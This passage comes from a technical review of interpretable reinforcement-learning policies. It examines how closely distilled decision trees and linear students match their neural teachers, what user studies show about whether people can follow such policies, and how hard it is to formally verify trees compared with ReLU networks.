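$$O(\log k + 2^d).$$

In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of the obstacles into lines that cut the maze into rectangles. The tree finds the rectangle containing the agent by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then sends the agent to the best corner of that rectangle. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests to a path through the tree.

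The title claims more than the theorem supports, because a tree's depth measures how many tests one decision takes, not how large the policy is. Ten obstacles and the goal give up to 21 lines in each direction, which make up to $22^2=484$ rectangles. Finding the rectangle that applies takes about ten tests, but someone who wants to understand the whole policy may have to read hundreds of leaves. The term $2^d$ is 4 in two dimensions, 256 in eight and about a million in twenty. Because the theorem gives an upper bound, good small trees may still exist in high dimensions, but it does not guarantee them.

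Small trees perform well on several tasks with up to eight variables, and Kohler and colleagues found relatively simple policies that solved Pong and HalfCheetah. But almost nine in ten of their policies were for classic control and only 1% were for Atari games, where a separate program had already turned the screen into a list of objects. A small tree for Pong shows that choosing a move can be simple once the positions of the ball and paddles are known. For a robot with a camera, finding the objects may be harder than choosing a move, and the tree's leaf count would not include that step.

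## Agreement state by state and behaviour over a whole episode

Most of the small trees and short formulas in this literature are students, simplified copies of a larger teacher policy. A student's simple boundaries show how the student acts, but how much they show about the teacher depends on how well the two match. Fidelity measures how often the two choose the same action in a given state, and return measures how well each performs over a whole episode. A student can match its teacher in most states and still fail the task, or choose differently in a quarter of states and do better than the teacher.

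### How one wrong action spreads

Because a policy's actions change the states that follow, a mistake can cost more than the step on which it happens. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that an episode has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the student disagrees with the teacher in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits. If $J$ is the total cost of an episode, then

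$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square comes from mistakes that lead to more mistakes. For example, a student following a path along a cliff might never find its way back after stepping off, and so get every later step wrong. With $T=200$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, it leaves the path in about 18% of episodes, on average about halfway through, and averages about 19 wrong steps per episode. A student that could return to the path after each mistake would average 0.2.

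DAgger addresses this problem by labelling the states the student visits with the teacher's actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with repeated rounds of data collection. The teacher can take some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor student would otherwise collect many examples from states that a better one never reaches.

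With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured on the states the students visit. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a single mistake is fatal, there is no recovery for DAgger to teach, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before.

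In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) distilled networks into linear policies using only the teacher's own episodes. Plain imitation was enough in a version of MountainCar with 50 levels of force, because small errors had little effect. In a pole-balancing task, small errors quickly added up to a fall, and the students did better on average, and more consistently, when training also took account of how much each action was worth.

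### Disagreements that cost nothing and disagreements that cost everything

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give an exact formula for the return that a student loses:

$$R(\text{teacher}) - R(\text{student}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big].$$

Here $R$ is the expected return, $s_t$ is the state the student reaches at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes there. $V$ and $Q$ are the teacher's values, as in Q-DAgger. Each term is therefore the expected return lost by taking the student's action instead of the teacher's at that step. It is zero where student and teacher agree, close to zero where two actions are about equally good, and large in what Bastani and colleagues call critical states. It is negative where the student's action is better than the teacher's. Fidelity depends only on how often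 the two differ, not on the size of these losses.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which the student with higher fidelity performs far worse. One student always goes left and the other always goes right. As the task gets longer, the share of steps on which the left-going student disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero, while the right-going student's share does not. Yet in a version with 300 steps, the teacher earns 300, the right-going student earns more than 299, and the left-going student earns 0 because its few disagreements include the one that matters. Collecting data from the student's own episodes does not solve this problem, since Bastani and colleagues already measured disagreement on the states each student visits. They addressed it with the weighting used in Q-DAgger, and obtained trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

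In the pole-balancing task of Dispoto and colleagues, a student can lose fidelity without changing how the pole moves. The task has 100 numbered actions, and the force of each is three times the sine of an angle that runs through two full turns over the list. Most forces therefore appear several times under different numbers, and a student that picks another number for practically the same force is counted as disagreeing.

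### A MountainCar student that disagrees in 8% of states

The MountainCar student of Dhebar and colleagues, whose two curved boundaries replaced a map of intermingled actions, is an example of disagreements that barely affect performance. Its teacher, a table rather than a neural network, held 151,941 numbers learned by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The student disagrees with this table in about 8.1% of states, mostly in the lower left of the plane, and still reaches the flag in 99.8% of episodes.

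The physics of the task helps to explain this. Pushing left instead of right for one step changes the velocity by 0.002, about 3% of the car's top speed, and a few correct pushes make up for it. The success rate is also lenient, because an episode counts as a success if the car arrives within 200 steps. The 92 teacher episodes that Dhebar and colleagues plotted took about 109 steps on average, so a student could take 80% more steps on average than its teacher and still succeed in every episode.

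The student's boundaries are smooth, but its rules are hard to read. It first checks whether

$$\left|\,0.96 - \frac{0.63}{\hat{x}^2} + \frac{0.28}{\hat{v}} - 0.22\,\hat{x}\hat{v}\,\right| \le 0.36,$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the position and velocity, rescaled to run from 1 to 2 over the values in the training data. If the condition fails, the car pushes left. If it holds, the second rule chooses between doing nothing and pushing right. For a car in the middle of both ranges, $\hat{x}=\hat{v}=1.5$, the left side is about 0.372, so the condition narrowly fails and the car pushes left.

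In the middle of the valley, the policy is almost the hand-written velocity rule, though few readers would guess this from the formula. At $\hat{x}=1.5$, the car pushes left below $\hat{v}\approx1.53$ and right above it. The thresholds are different at other positions, and in some places there is a band of "do nothing" between left and right. A plot makes all of this easy to see. The boundary has simple geometry but a complicated equation, so a measure of its geometric simplicity is a poor guide to how simple the equation is.

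### Lunar landings

Mistakes have more severe consequences in LunarLander, and there higher fidelity can go with worse results. Dhebar and colleagues trained trees on two samples of a network's decisions, one with states in the proportions in which they occurred and one with about equally many states for each action. Trees from the first sample agreed with the network in 81.7% of test states and completed 48% of episodes. Trees from the balanced sample agreed in only 71.5% but completed 93%, and they had fewer rules. Common actions dominate ordinary data, so a tree can agree with the network in most states and still miss a rare action that prevents a crash. Balancing the sample probably helped because it gave the rare actions more weight.

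Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found a similar reversal. They recorded 1,000 episodes from each of several trained networks and fitted three kinds of student to the recorded states and actions, without a DAgger step. For LunarLander, they report each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Teacher's training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
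|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

The DQN tree agreed with its teacher in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%. Despite its higher agreement, the tree earned less than half of its teacher's return, while the logistic regression earned nearly double its teacher's.

The tree probably failed for two reasons. Some of its disagreements with the teacher may have fallen in critical states, where a wrong action has serious consequences. It was also trained only on states from the teacher's episodes, so once a mistake took the lander outside those states, the tree's choices depended on how far its rectangles happened to extend.

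Logistic regression has the same form as the linear policy for MountainCar, with one score per action. With four actions and eight state variables, it has only 36 parameters, too few to reproduce an intricate boundary. This limit helps if much of the intricacy is error. Qian and colleagues count the DQN network among their weaker agents. Under the formula of Bastani and colleagues, a student can beat its teacher only by choosing better actions in some of the states the student visits.

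The fitted scores suggest what those better actions were. When the lander is upright, centred over the pad and neither drifting nor turning, the student fires the main engine at height 1 if the lander is falling faster than about 1.03 (both in the task's own units). The limit is 0.44 at height 0.5 and 0.22 at height 0.25. The permitted speed decreases roughly in proportion to the height, which is a sensible way to land. But these scores describe the student, and the network chooses a different action in 27% of states, so it may not brake this way.

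A return of 198.4% may also be less impressive than it sounds. The student would reach the usual threshold of 200 only if its teacher averaged at least 101, and the last column of the table suggests that the teacher earned less. If the three linear students crashed about equally badly, the DQN network earned less than a fifth of what the PPO network did.

The linear regressions failed for a different reason. They treat the action numbers as quantities and round the result, although the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Action 0 is "do nothing", 1 is "fire left engine" and 2 is "fire main engine". In a state where doing nothing and firing the main engine are both plausible, the regression averages 0 and 2 to get 1, and the lander fires its left engine. The policy is useless even though its boundaries are parallel planes, which are about as simple as boundaries can be.

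### Adding pieces where the student acts badly

Deproost and colleagues start from the observation that a single simple function is often too crude for the whole state space but good enough for most of it. Their method, published in May 2026, divides the state space into pieces and uses one linear function in each. It is meant for continuous actions, where two policies rarely agree exactly and fidelity in the usual sense does not apply.

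Each piece has a central point, called a codeword, and a state belongs to the piece with the nearest codeword. The method starts with one piece and repeats four steps:

1. Fit each piece's linear function to the teacher's actions in that piece.
2. Find the states that lie more than a set distance from their codeword.
3. Rate the student's action in each of these states with the critic, a second network that estimates $Q$ and comes from the teacher's training, and keep the states with the lowest ratings.
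4. Group these states into clusters, and make the cluster centres new codewords.

The method aims to add pieces where simplification lowers value. But step 3 uses $Q$ rather than the gap $V-Q$, so it finds states with poor prospects, whatever the cause. A lander that is about to crash has a low $Q$ even if the student does exactly what the teacher would do, so the method can add pieces where nothing is wrong with the student. Ranking states by the gap would fit the purpose better.

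Deproost and colleagues compared this method with a variant that places new codewords at random, over 20 runs on each task:

| Task | Teacher's return | Critic-driven | Random | Pieces, critic-driven | Pieces, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
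| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, the critic-driven students earned similar returns with about half as many pieces or fewer. This does not prove that the critic chose better places, because the random variant might have done just as well if it had stopped earlier. BipedalWalker gives stronger evidence, since random placement used three times as many pieces there and did worse. However, the critic-driven student still lost 28% of its teacher's return on that task, and it isn't simple. With 24 state variables and four motors, each of its 117 pieces needs 124 numbers, or about 14,500 in total.

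MountainCarContinuous allows a much smaller student. One run produced three pieces, where $F$ is the force, limited to the range from −1 to 1:

| Codeword (position, velocity) | Force |
|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | $F=-8.972x+30.034v-6.660$ |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | $F=-1.846x+39.945v-1.567$ |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | $F=1$ |

(The −175 in the paper's last codeword is evidently missing its decimal point.) The codewords have almost the same velocity, so the pieces are nearly vertical strips, with borders at positions of about −0.73 and −0.37. A car at rest at −0.5 is in the middle strip and gets a force of −0.64, which drives it up the left slope. At −0.85 the force on a car at rest is +0.97, and the car turns back. When it passes −0.6 with a velocity of 0.03, the middle strip's function gives +0.74, because the velocity term now outweighs the constant. From −0.37 onwards the engine runs at full power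 to the right.

A reader can also find a weakness in these formulas. If we take the printed codewords at face value, a car that starts at rest at −0.35 gets full force to the right. But from about −0.31 onwards, gravity is stronger than the engine, so the car rolls back and keeps rocking around that point. The return doesn't reveal this problem because episodes start between −0.6 and −0.4. We can't tell from the formulas whether the teacher has the same weakness without starting it at −0.35 too.

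Deproost and colleagues concede that the borders between pieces may be too complex to give any insight, and suggest thinking in terms of the nearest codeword instead. The borders are easy to draw in MountainCar, but in a space of 24 dimensions a reader would have to compare distances to more than a hundred points.

### Explaining a policy or replacing it

A student explains its teacher to the extent that someone who reads the student can predict the teacher. Fidelity on the states in question is the right starting point for measuring this, but it needs a baseline. In two Atari games, the A2C networks that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so a student could match them perfectly by always choosing that action. A student with high fidelity may also be unlikely to match its teacher for many steps in a row. If disagreements fell at random, a student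 with 92% fidelity would match its teacher for ten consecutive steps only 43% of the time, and one with 78% fidelity only 8% of the time.

The student's return should also be close to the teacher's. A much higher return counts against an explanation as much as a much lower one, because the student can only outperform the teacher by choosing different actions. The logistic regression that nearly doubled its teacher's return may be better at landing, but that makes it a poor explanation of why the DQN lands badly.

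If the student takes over the task, fidelity stops mattering. Dhebar and colleagues cut one of their LunarLander trees down to its top four rules, which completed 51% of episodes. They then adjusted the numbers in these rules to increase the return, without looking at the network's actions again, and the figure rose to 96%, slightly above the network's 94%. In another task, a chain of five jointed links has to lift its free end with a single motor. The adjusted and pruned student has one rule, uses two of the ten state variables and succeeds in 99% of episodes, against 89% for the network. In a plotted episode, the network's torque changes erratically, while the student's is regular. With ten links, one student could lift the chain by applying constant torque. This policy has no boundaries, and finding it reveals something new about the task but almost nothing about the network.

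As in the two-by-two grid, the small policy that performs best is often not the one that copies the teacher most closely. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed the best possible trees of a given size for small tasks with a known, finite set of states. Trees with seven tests came close to the best policy of any size in 8 of 13 tasks. Trees trained by imitation did significantly worse, because they used some of their few tests to copy the teacher in states they never reached.

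Researchers do not always keep the two aims apart. Dispoto and colleagues say they want the linear policy most similar to the expert, with a particular interest in matching its performance, rather than the best linear policy. In a stock-trading task, their student learned to buy when the best-priced offers to buy were larger than the best-priced offers to sell, and to sell short in the opposite case. They present this rule as the strategy behind the more complex teacher. The student's profits were close enough to the teacher's for the rule to be useful. But the teacher's own importance scores gave substantial weight to most of the variables, not just these two, so the rule may explain where the profit came from without accurately describing how the teacher decided.

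Premise 1, that decision boundaries fix what a policy does, holds for the teacher and the student separately. It supports inferring the teacher's behaviour from the student's boundaries only if the two policies choose the same action in every state, as they do when someone rewrites a ReLU network exactly as a tree. If the policies are merely similar, the effect of a small difference depends on the task. In MountainCar, disagreement in 8% of states did no serious harm, but in a task that Bastani and colleagues constructed, disagreement in a vanishing share of states eliminated the entire return. This problem arises when researchers measure the student's boundaries but keep the network in control, and they can avoid it by using the student to control the system instead.

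## Whether people can follow policies with simple boundaries

If a simple student policy controls the system directly, its fidelity to the teacher no longer matters, but people still have to be able to read it. Premise 3 is that the lower a policy's complexity score, the more easily a person can work out its action. Most studies test this by having people trace one decision with the policy in front of them. Predicting actions from memory, spotting faults and liking an explanation are different from tracing a decision, and a score that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

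### A flat boundary that people read slowly

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three CartPole policies: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. In a decision list, one answer to each test leads straight to an action and the other leads to the next test. For each policy, participants predicted the actions it would take in five states by tracing it by hand. The researchers timed the participants and had them rate statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

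Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The differences in time were consistent from person to person. The statistic that Silva and colleagues used would be 30 if the three times had fallen in the same order for all 15 people, and it was 26. The researchers do not report how many predictions were correct, so the results are evidence about effort but not accuracy.

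The network had no hidden layer and no activation functions, the steps (such as ReLU's cut-off at zero) that let a network bend its boundary. It only compared two weighted sums, like the linear policy for MountainCar, so it had two decision regions and one flat boundary, the simplest possible boundary between two actions. Silva and colleagues also replaced the weights with binary ones to make the arithmetic easier, which may move the boundary but leaves it flat. Participants were still slower with the network. When they saw the original weights afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

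The number of decision regions therefore doesn't predict this result, and neither does the number of leaves in an oblique tree, which is two for any flat boundary. The number of leaves in a tree with single-variable tests predicts it better, because slanted boundaries need many leaves. People seem to find a few comparisons easier than a few additions, but that doesn't mean they would find a staircase of 50 leaves easier than one sum. Silva and colleagues trained the tree as a separate policy, so it didn't have to match the network's boundary.

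### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, kept the policy constant and changed only its format. They recruited 231 online workers through Mechanical Turk. Participants first watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. Afterward, they repeated the task with a description of the policy in view.

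Each participant received one of four formats: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, a text, or a simplified and indented version of the text. The tree came from a collection in which no tree has more than seven tests. Tambwekar and colleagues counted correct answers in the second round and also computed a score for improvement:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}.$$

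Here $\delta_{in}$ is 1 if the participant answered question $n$ of round $i$ correctly and −1 otherwise, and $c_{in}$ is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The score ranges from −8 to 8, and it falls if an explanation makes someone more confident in a wrong answer.

Of the four questions, people with the tree got about 1.1 more right than people with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. On the improvement score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of it. But participants with little experience of computer science got about one more question right with either text than with the tree. Some of them did worse with the program than without it, and one wrote that it had made them doubt their first choice.

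All four formats describe the same policy, with the same decision regions, boundaries and smallest tree, so no measure of the policy itself can explain why the results differed between them. Premise 2 requires a number that does not depend on how someone writes the policy down. Such a number cannot reflect the effect of format, which here changed the result by more than one question in four. Premise 3 can therefore hold only for a given format and a given kind of reader.

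### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most careful experiments on complexity within one format. The researchers hand-wrote decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, to control every detail. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

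Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 367. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions. Participants worked out a recommendation (simulation), checked a given one (verification), or decided whether changing one input would change whether a given recommendation was correct (counterfactual). They could see the rules throughout. Across the experiments, the researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 10, the number of terms in each recommendation, the number of newly defined concepts from 1 to 5, and how often the inputs recurred. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. The table gives the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly.

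| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| Concepts written out in each rule instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |

New concepts had significant effects for both medicines and recipes, while repetition had none for either. Length had significant effects for only one of the two. This was recipes according to the paper's text, but it appears to be medicines according to the paper's table of significance tests.

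A new concept slowed Lage and colleagues' participants as much as five or six extra rules did. This gives a rough estimate of the time added by variables such as pole urgency, the weighted sum of angle and angular velocity that Al-Tamari and Kadour added to keep their tree shallow. If the numbers carried over to trees, a new variable that reduced 50 leaves to two would save much more time than it added, while one that reduced six leaves to two would save about four seconds and add six. They may not carry over exactly, because someone reading a list may scan every rule, whereas someone reading a tree follows one path. The participants also saw new rules in every question, while an operator could learn pole urgency once and use it for years.

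How hard a tree is to follow seems to depend most on path length. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues asked people questions about classification trees of different shapes. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it, which mattered more than the tree's overall size. This supports average path length as a measure of the work in tracing a typical decision, but not of how hard the whole tree is to understand.

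None of Lage and colleagues' changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded many of the people most likely to make mistakes, so extra difficulty would have appeared mainly as extra time. They cite a housing-price experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the outputs of longer models less accurately, and work by Allahyari and Lavesson in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. The effect of size therefore varies, even among models that people read directly.

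The type of question affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and in the experiment on length the odds of answering them correctly were at most about a quarter of those for simulation. A counterfactual question about a policy asks whether a decision boundary lies between two states. Wu and colleagues imagined doctors asking this kind of question by changing a patient's values to see what happens. People can thus be good at finding the action in one state but much worse at saying where the action changes.

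Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, relied on Lage and colleagues' results instead of recruiting new participants. They studied networks that hold a pendulum upright, make a simulated robot run, or steer a car. They fitted a decision tree to the activity of individual units in each network, then measured the number of paths in each tree, the length of the paths and the number of new concepts. One of their own measures, which is high when each unit responds to a single behaviour, correlated with these quantities at 0.43 to 0.51 for the pendulum and at 0.66 to 0.77 for driving. From such correlations, they concluded that people would find these networks more interpretable.

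That conclusion depends on two proxy measures agreeing. Wang and colleagues also count a concept whenever a new symbol appears in a tree. In the pendulum task, which has two state variables, the averages are between 1.5 and 1.9, so the count appears to be the number of variables in use. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, ordinary inputs did not count as new concepts, and the six-second delay applied only to combinations that people had to learn.

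None of these studies of policies varied a policy's complexity while keeping its format and variables fixed, which would test premise 3 directly. Such a test could start with two trees like those that distinguished path length from leaf count, one with 33 leaves and an average path of 1.25 tests, the other with four leaves and an average path of two. If path length determines how much work it takes to trace a decision, people should find typical actions faster in the larger tree. They should still do better with the smaller tree on questions about the whole policy, such as whether it ever brakes at low speed. The test could vary the number of decision regions separately by changing the actions at the leaves, since neighbouring leaves with the same action form a single region.

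### Rules about unnamed features

Qian and colleagues tested tracing in a setting where the variables have no meaning. A network reduces the screen of the game MsPacman to 16 numbers, and a decision tree uses them to choose one of nine numbered actions. In the worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. A reader can easily follow these steps but learns nothing from them about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues list this lack of meaning as a limitation of their method.

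Qian and colleagues gave 50 people the tree and four states, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded their answers, response times and trust ratings from 1 to 5. They chart the results but don't state the average accuracy, time or rating. Participants saw only one kind of model, so however well they did, the study could not have shown that simpler trees are easier to follow. Qian and colleagues still conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust.

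Qian and colleagues also based their questions on a tree that they had cut to three levels of tests to make it legible, but it was the full tree that earned almost the same return as the original network. Showing that a tree is both readable and effective requires a single tree that people can follow and that also plays the game well.

The questions do not fit the printed tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the first test in the tree uses feature 13, and the thresholds in the worked example are 20.08 or less. Participants could not have applied the first test unless they were meant to treat missing features as zero. Perhaps they saw a different tree, or more information than the appendix lists. Until this is clear, even high accuracy in the charts would be hard to interpret.

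### Predicting without the policy in view

A CartPole policy makes 50 decisions per second of simulated time, so nobody could supervise it by tracing each one. A supervisor would need to know the policy well enough to predict its next move, which is closer to Lipton's strict sense of simulatability. None of the studies of policies tested this by letting people learn a policy and then taking the description away. The first round of Tambwekar and colleagues' study comes closest, because participants predicted the car's behaviour after only watching it. However, they had not yet seen the policy, and the researchers used their answers as individual baselines.

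Complexity scores may be a poor guide to whether people can follow a policy, because the number of things they have to remember depends on what they already know. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as the names of three American agencies. Similarly, pole urgency would be one item for a control engineer but several for a newcomer.

A shorter explanation may not help people understand a system better. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system. Completeness was important for helping participants understand accurately how the system worked. If this also holds for policies, pruning a tree could make each decision easier to trace but leave people with a less accurate idea of what the policy does in unusual states.

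### Spotting faults

A short policy can make a fault visible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python program with six conditions, distilled from a network that plays Pong. One of the conditions tests the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. This works in the ordinary game, where the two heights are 99.9% correlated, but not in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After the researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that condition, the program played as well as before in the ordinary game and no longer lost performance in the modified one.

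This shows how easy a readable program is to repair once someone knows what is wrong. It is weaker evidence that readers would find the fault themselves, because earlier work had already reported the same mistake in other Pong policies. Readers may find it harder to notice what a program fails to do. In Seaquest, the program did not bring rescued divers to the surface, because the game's reward did not encourage it. Kohler and colleagues noticed this from a ranking of the variables that mattered most to the program and watching it play. They then added one line, which raised the share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

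Experiments with other kinds of models give little reason to expect that people who can trace a model will also catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), the final version of the housing study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could simulate a small transparent model better than an opaque one, but transparency did not help them notice when the model made a serious error.

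In a related study of clinical decision support, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one, so they spent time on the explanations. But they spent no more time when the explanation was wrong. They may have noticed some errors without slowing down, so time per case is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they caught.

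Participants in Lage and colleagues' verification task checked only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, so the correct answer could be yes even if the rules were dangerous. To test whether people find faults in policies, researchers could plant a fault such as the Pong program's reliance on the opponent, tell participants what the policy is for, and count how many find the fault in trees of different sizes. None of the studies above did this, so no complexity score has been shown to predict whether people will spot a fault in a policy.

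### Liking an explanation

Kohler and colleagues also surveyed 19 machine learning practitioners about four Pong policies. One was the researchers' own program, and the other three were a set of polynomial equations, a list of rules and a set of logical formulas. The practitioners rated each policy from 0 to 10 for explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. They gave the program the highest scores for the first three, with the logical formulas second. They did not have to predict an action or correct anything, and were told, "You do not have to carefully read them", so their ratings are first impressions. The policies also came from different methods and differed in length, notation and boundaries, so we can't tell from the survey which of these differences affected the ratings.

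Several of the program's tests are oblique but simple in form. One subtracts the ball's height from the paddle's and compares the result with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues argue that such tests remain easy to understand because the difference is a distance. This is plausible because a vertical distance means something to a Pong player, unlike the weighted sum in Engelhardt and colleagues' CartPole rule. It would explain why people might accept these tests even though a study by Hayete and Bienkowska, cited by Lage and colleagues, found a preference for trees without oblique tests.

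In Lage and colleagues' experiments, difficulty ratings rose with the number of rules, the number of terms and especially the number of new concepts. Complexity scores thus predicted what people found easy to use as well as how long they took. The researchers caution that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may like whatever is quick.

*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) tests computed measures of complexity against people's choices more directly. Participants chose between pairs of solutions to a combinatorial problem, and the paper models their choices with three measures of complexity. In an exploratory analysis, larger differences on all three measures went with faster choices, but this pattern did not fully recur in the main analysis. Participants compared solutions rather than policies, so a measure that predicted these choices would still need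 to be tested on decision boundaries.

People can also prefer a format other than the one they use best. Tambwekar and colleagues' participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, but the tree led to more correct predictions on average. They found the program harder to use than any other format, even though it contained the same logic as the tree. Participants whose opening video showed the car reaching the finish line were also significantly more positive than those who saw it crash, although the same policy was driving in both videos.

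## Whether simple policies are easier to check by computer

Some researchers have also measured interpretability by how long a computer takes to check a policy. Checking a policy is a different task from reading it, because a verification program has to determine what the policy does in every state of a region, usually infinitely many, while a person who traces a decision learns what it does in one state. In their paper on editable Pong programs, Kohler and colleagues note that one can always compute the rules behind a distilled tree's action, but that people cannot do this themselves when the tree is deep.

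### One query for a tree and a network

A verification query checks whether a policy takes a given action anywhere in a given set of states. In their study of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a LunarLander policy ever pushes the lander towards the ground when it is near the ground. This query also needs a condition on the lander's angle, because none of the engines that the Farama Foundation lists pushes an upright lander down. The main engine does so only if the lander has tipped over by more than 90 degrees, or about 1.57 radians. The query can therefore cover all states with a height of at most 0.3 and an angle of at least 1.6, with "fire main engine" as the action. If the policy takes that action in any of these states, the solver returns one such state, called a counterexample. Otherwise, it proves that the policy never fires the main engine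 in these states.

For a tree with single-variable tests, the program can check the leaves one at a time. Each leaf is a box defined by an interval for each state variable. Suppose one leaf fires the main engine when the height is at most 0.5 and the lander is falling faster than 0.2, whatever its angle. This box overlaps the query's region, so an upside-down lander at height 0.2, falling at 0.3, is a counterexample. A leaf that fires the engine only above a height of 0.5 cannot contain a counterexample. With 1,024 leaves and eight state variables, the check takes at most about 8,000 interval comparisons.

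A ReLU network's scores are linear only while the same units stay on. A solver can therefore assume one pattern of on and off units and use linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to look for a counterexample to the property being checked. Two hidden layers of 64 units have up to $2^{128}$ patterns, or about $3\times10^{38}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

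Solvers can often rule out most on/off patterns of a network's units. The four-unit network that computes the MountainCar velocity rule has 16 conceivable patterns, but only five ever occur. If a query is limited to velocities below −0.01, the bounds on velocity show that only the second unit can be on, which leaves a single linear problem. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex program initially allows violations of the ReLU rule, then repairs them, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. One property was that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

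### What the solver times compare

In 2018 Bastani and colleagues timed a tree and a network on Pong. They asked how far the state variables can move from a given state $s$ before the action can change. If a leaf allows variable $i$ to range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the answer for a tree with single-variable tests is

$$\varepsilon(s) = \min_{\text{leaves with another action}}\ \max_i\ \max(l_i - s_i,\ s_i - u_i,\ 0),$$

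which is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Bastani and colleagues computed it with a small linear program for each leaf. Their tree had 769 nodes and took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. For a network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and found no answer within an hour on the fifth.

The tree was not trained to imitate the network, so the two policies had different boundaries. They also needed different software, which is why Kohler and colleagues consider it hard to draw conclusions from the comparison. The network's check was less demanding, since Reluplex located the change only to within 0.1, while the tree method located it to within 0.00001.

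The network times are also out of date, so the gap that Bastani and colleagues measured is a poor guide to how today's solvers perform. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools. The winner computes bounds for all units on graphics processors and splits cases only where the bounds don't settle the query. The benchmarks include the collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, and an image classifier with 138 million. Some queries about the classifier let only a single pixel vary, so its size overstates what the tools can handle. Trees also have specialized solvers, such as the one used in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

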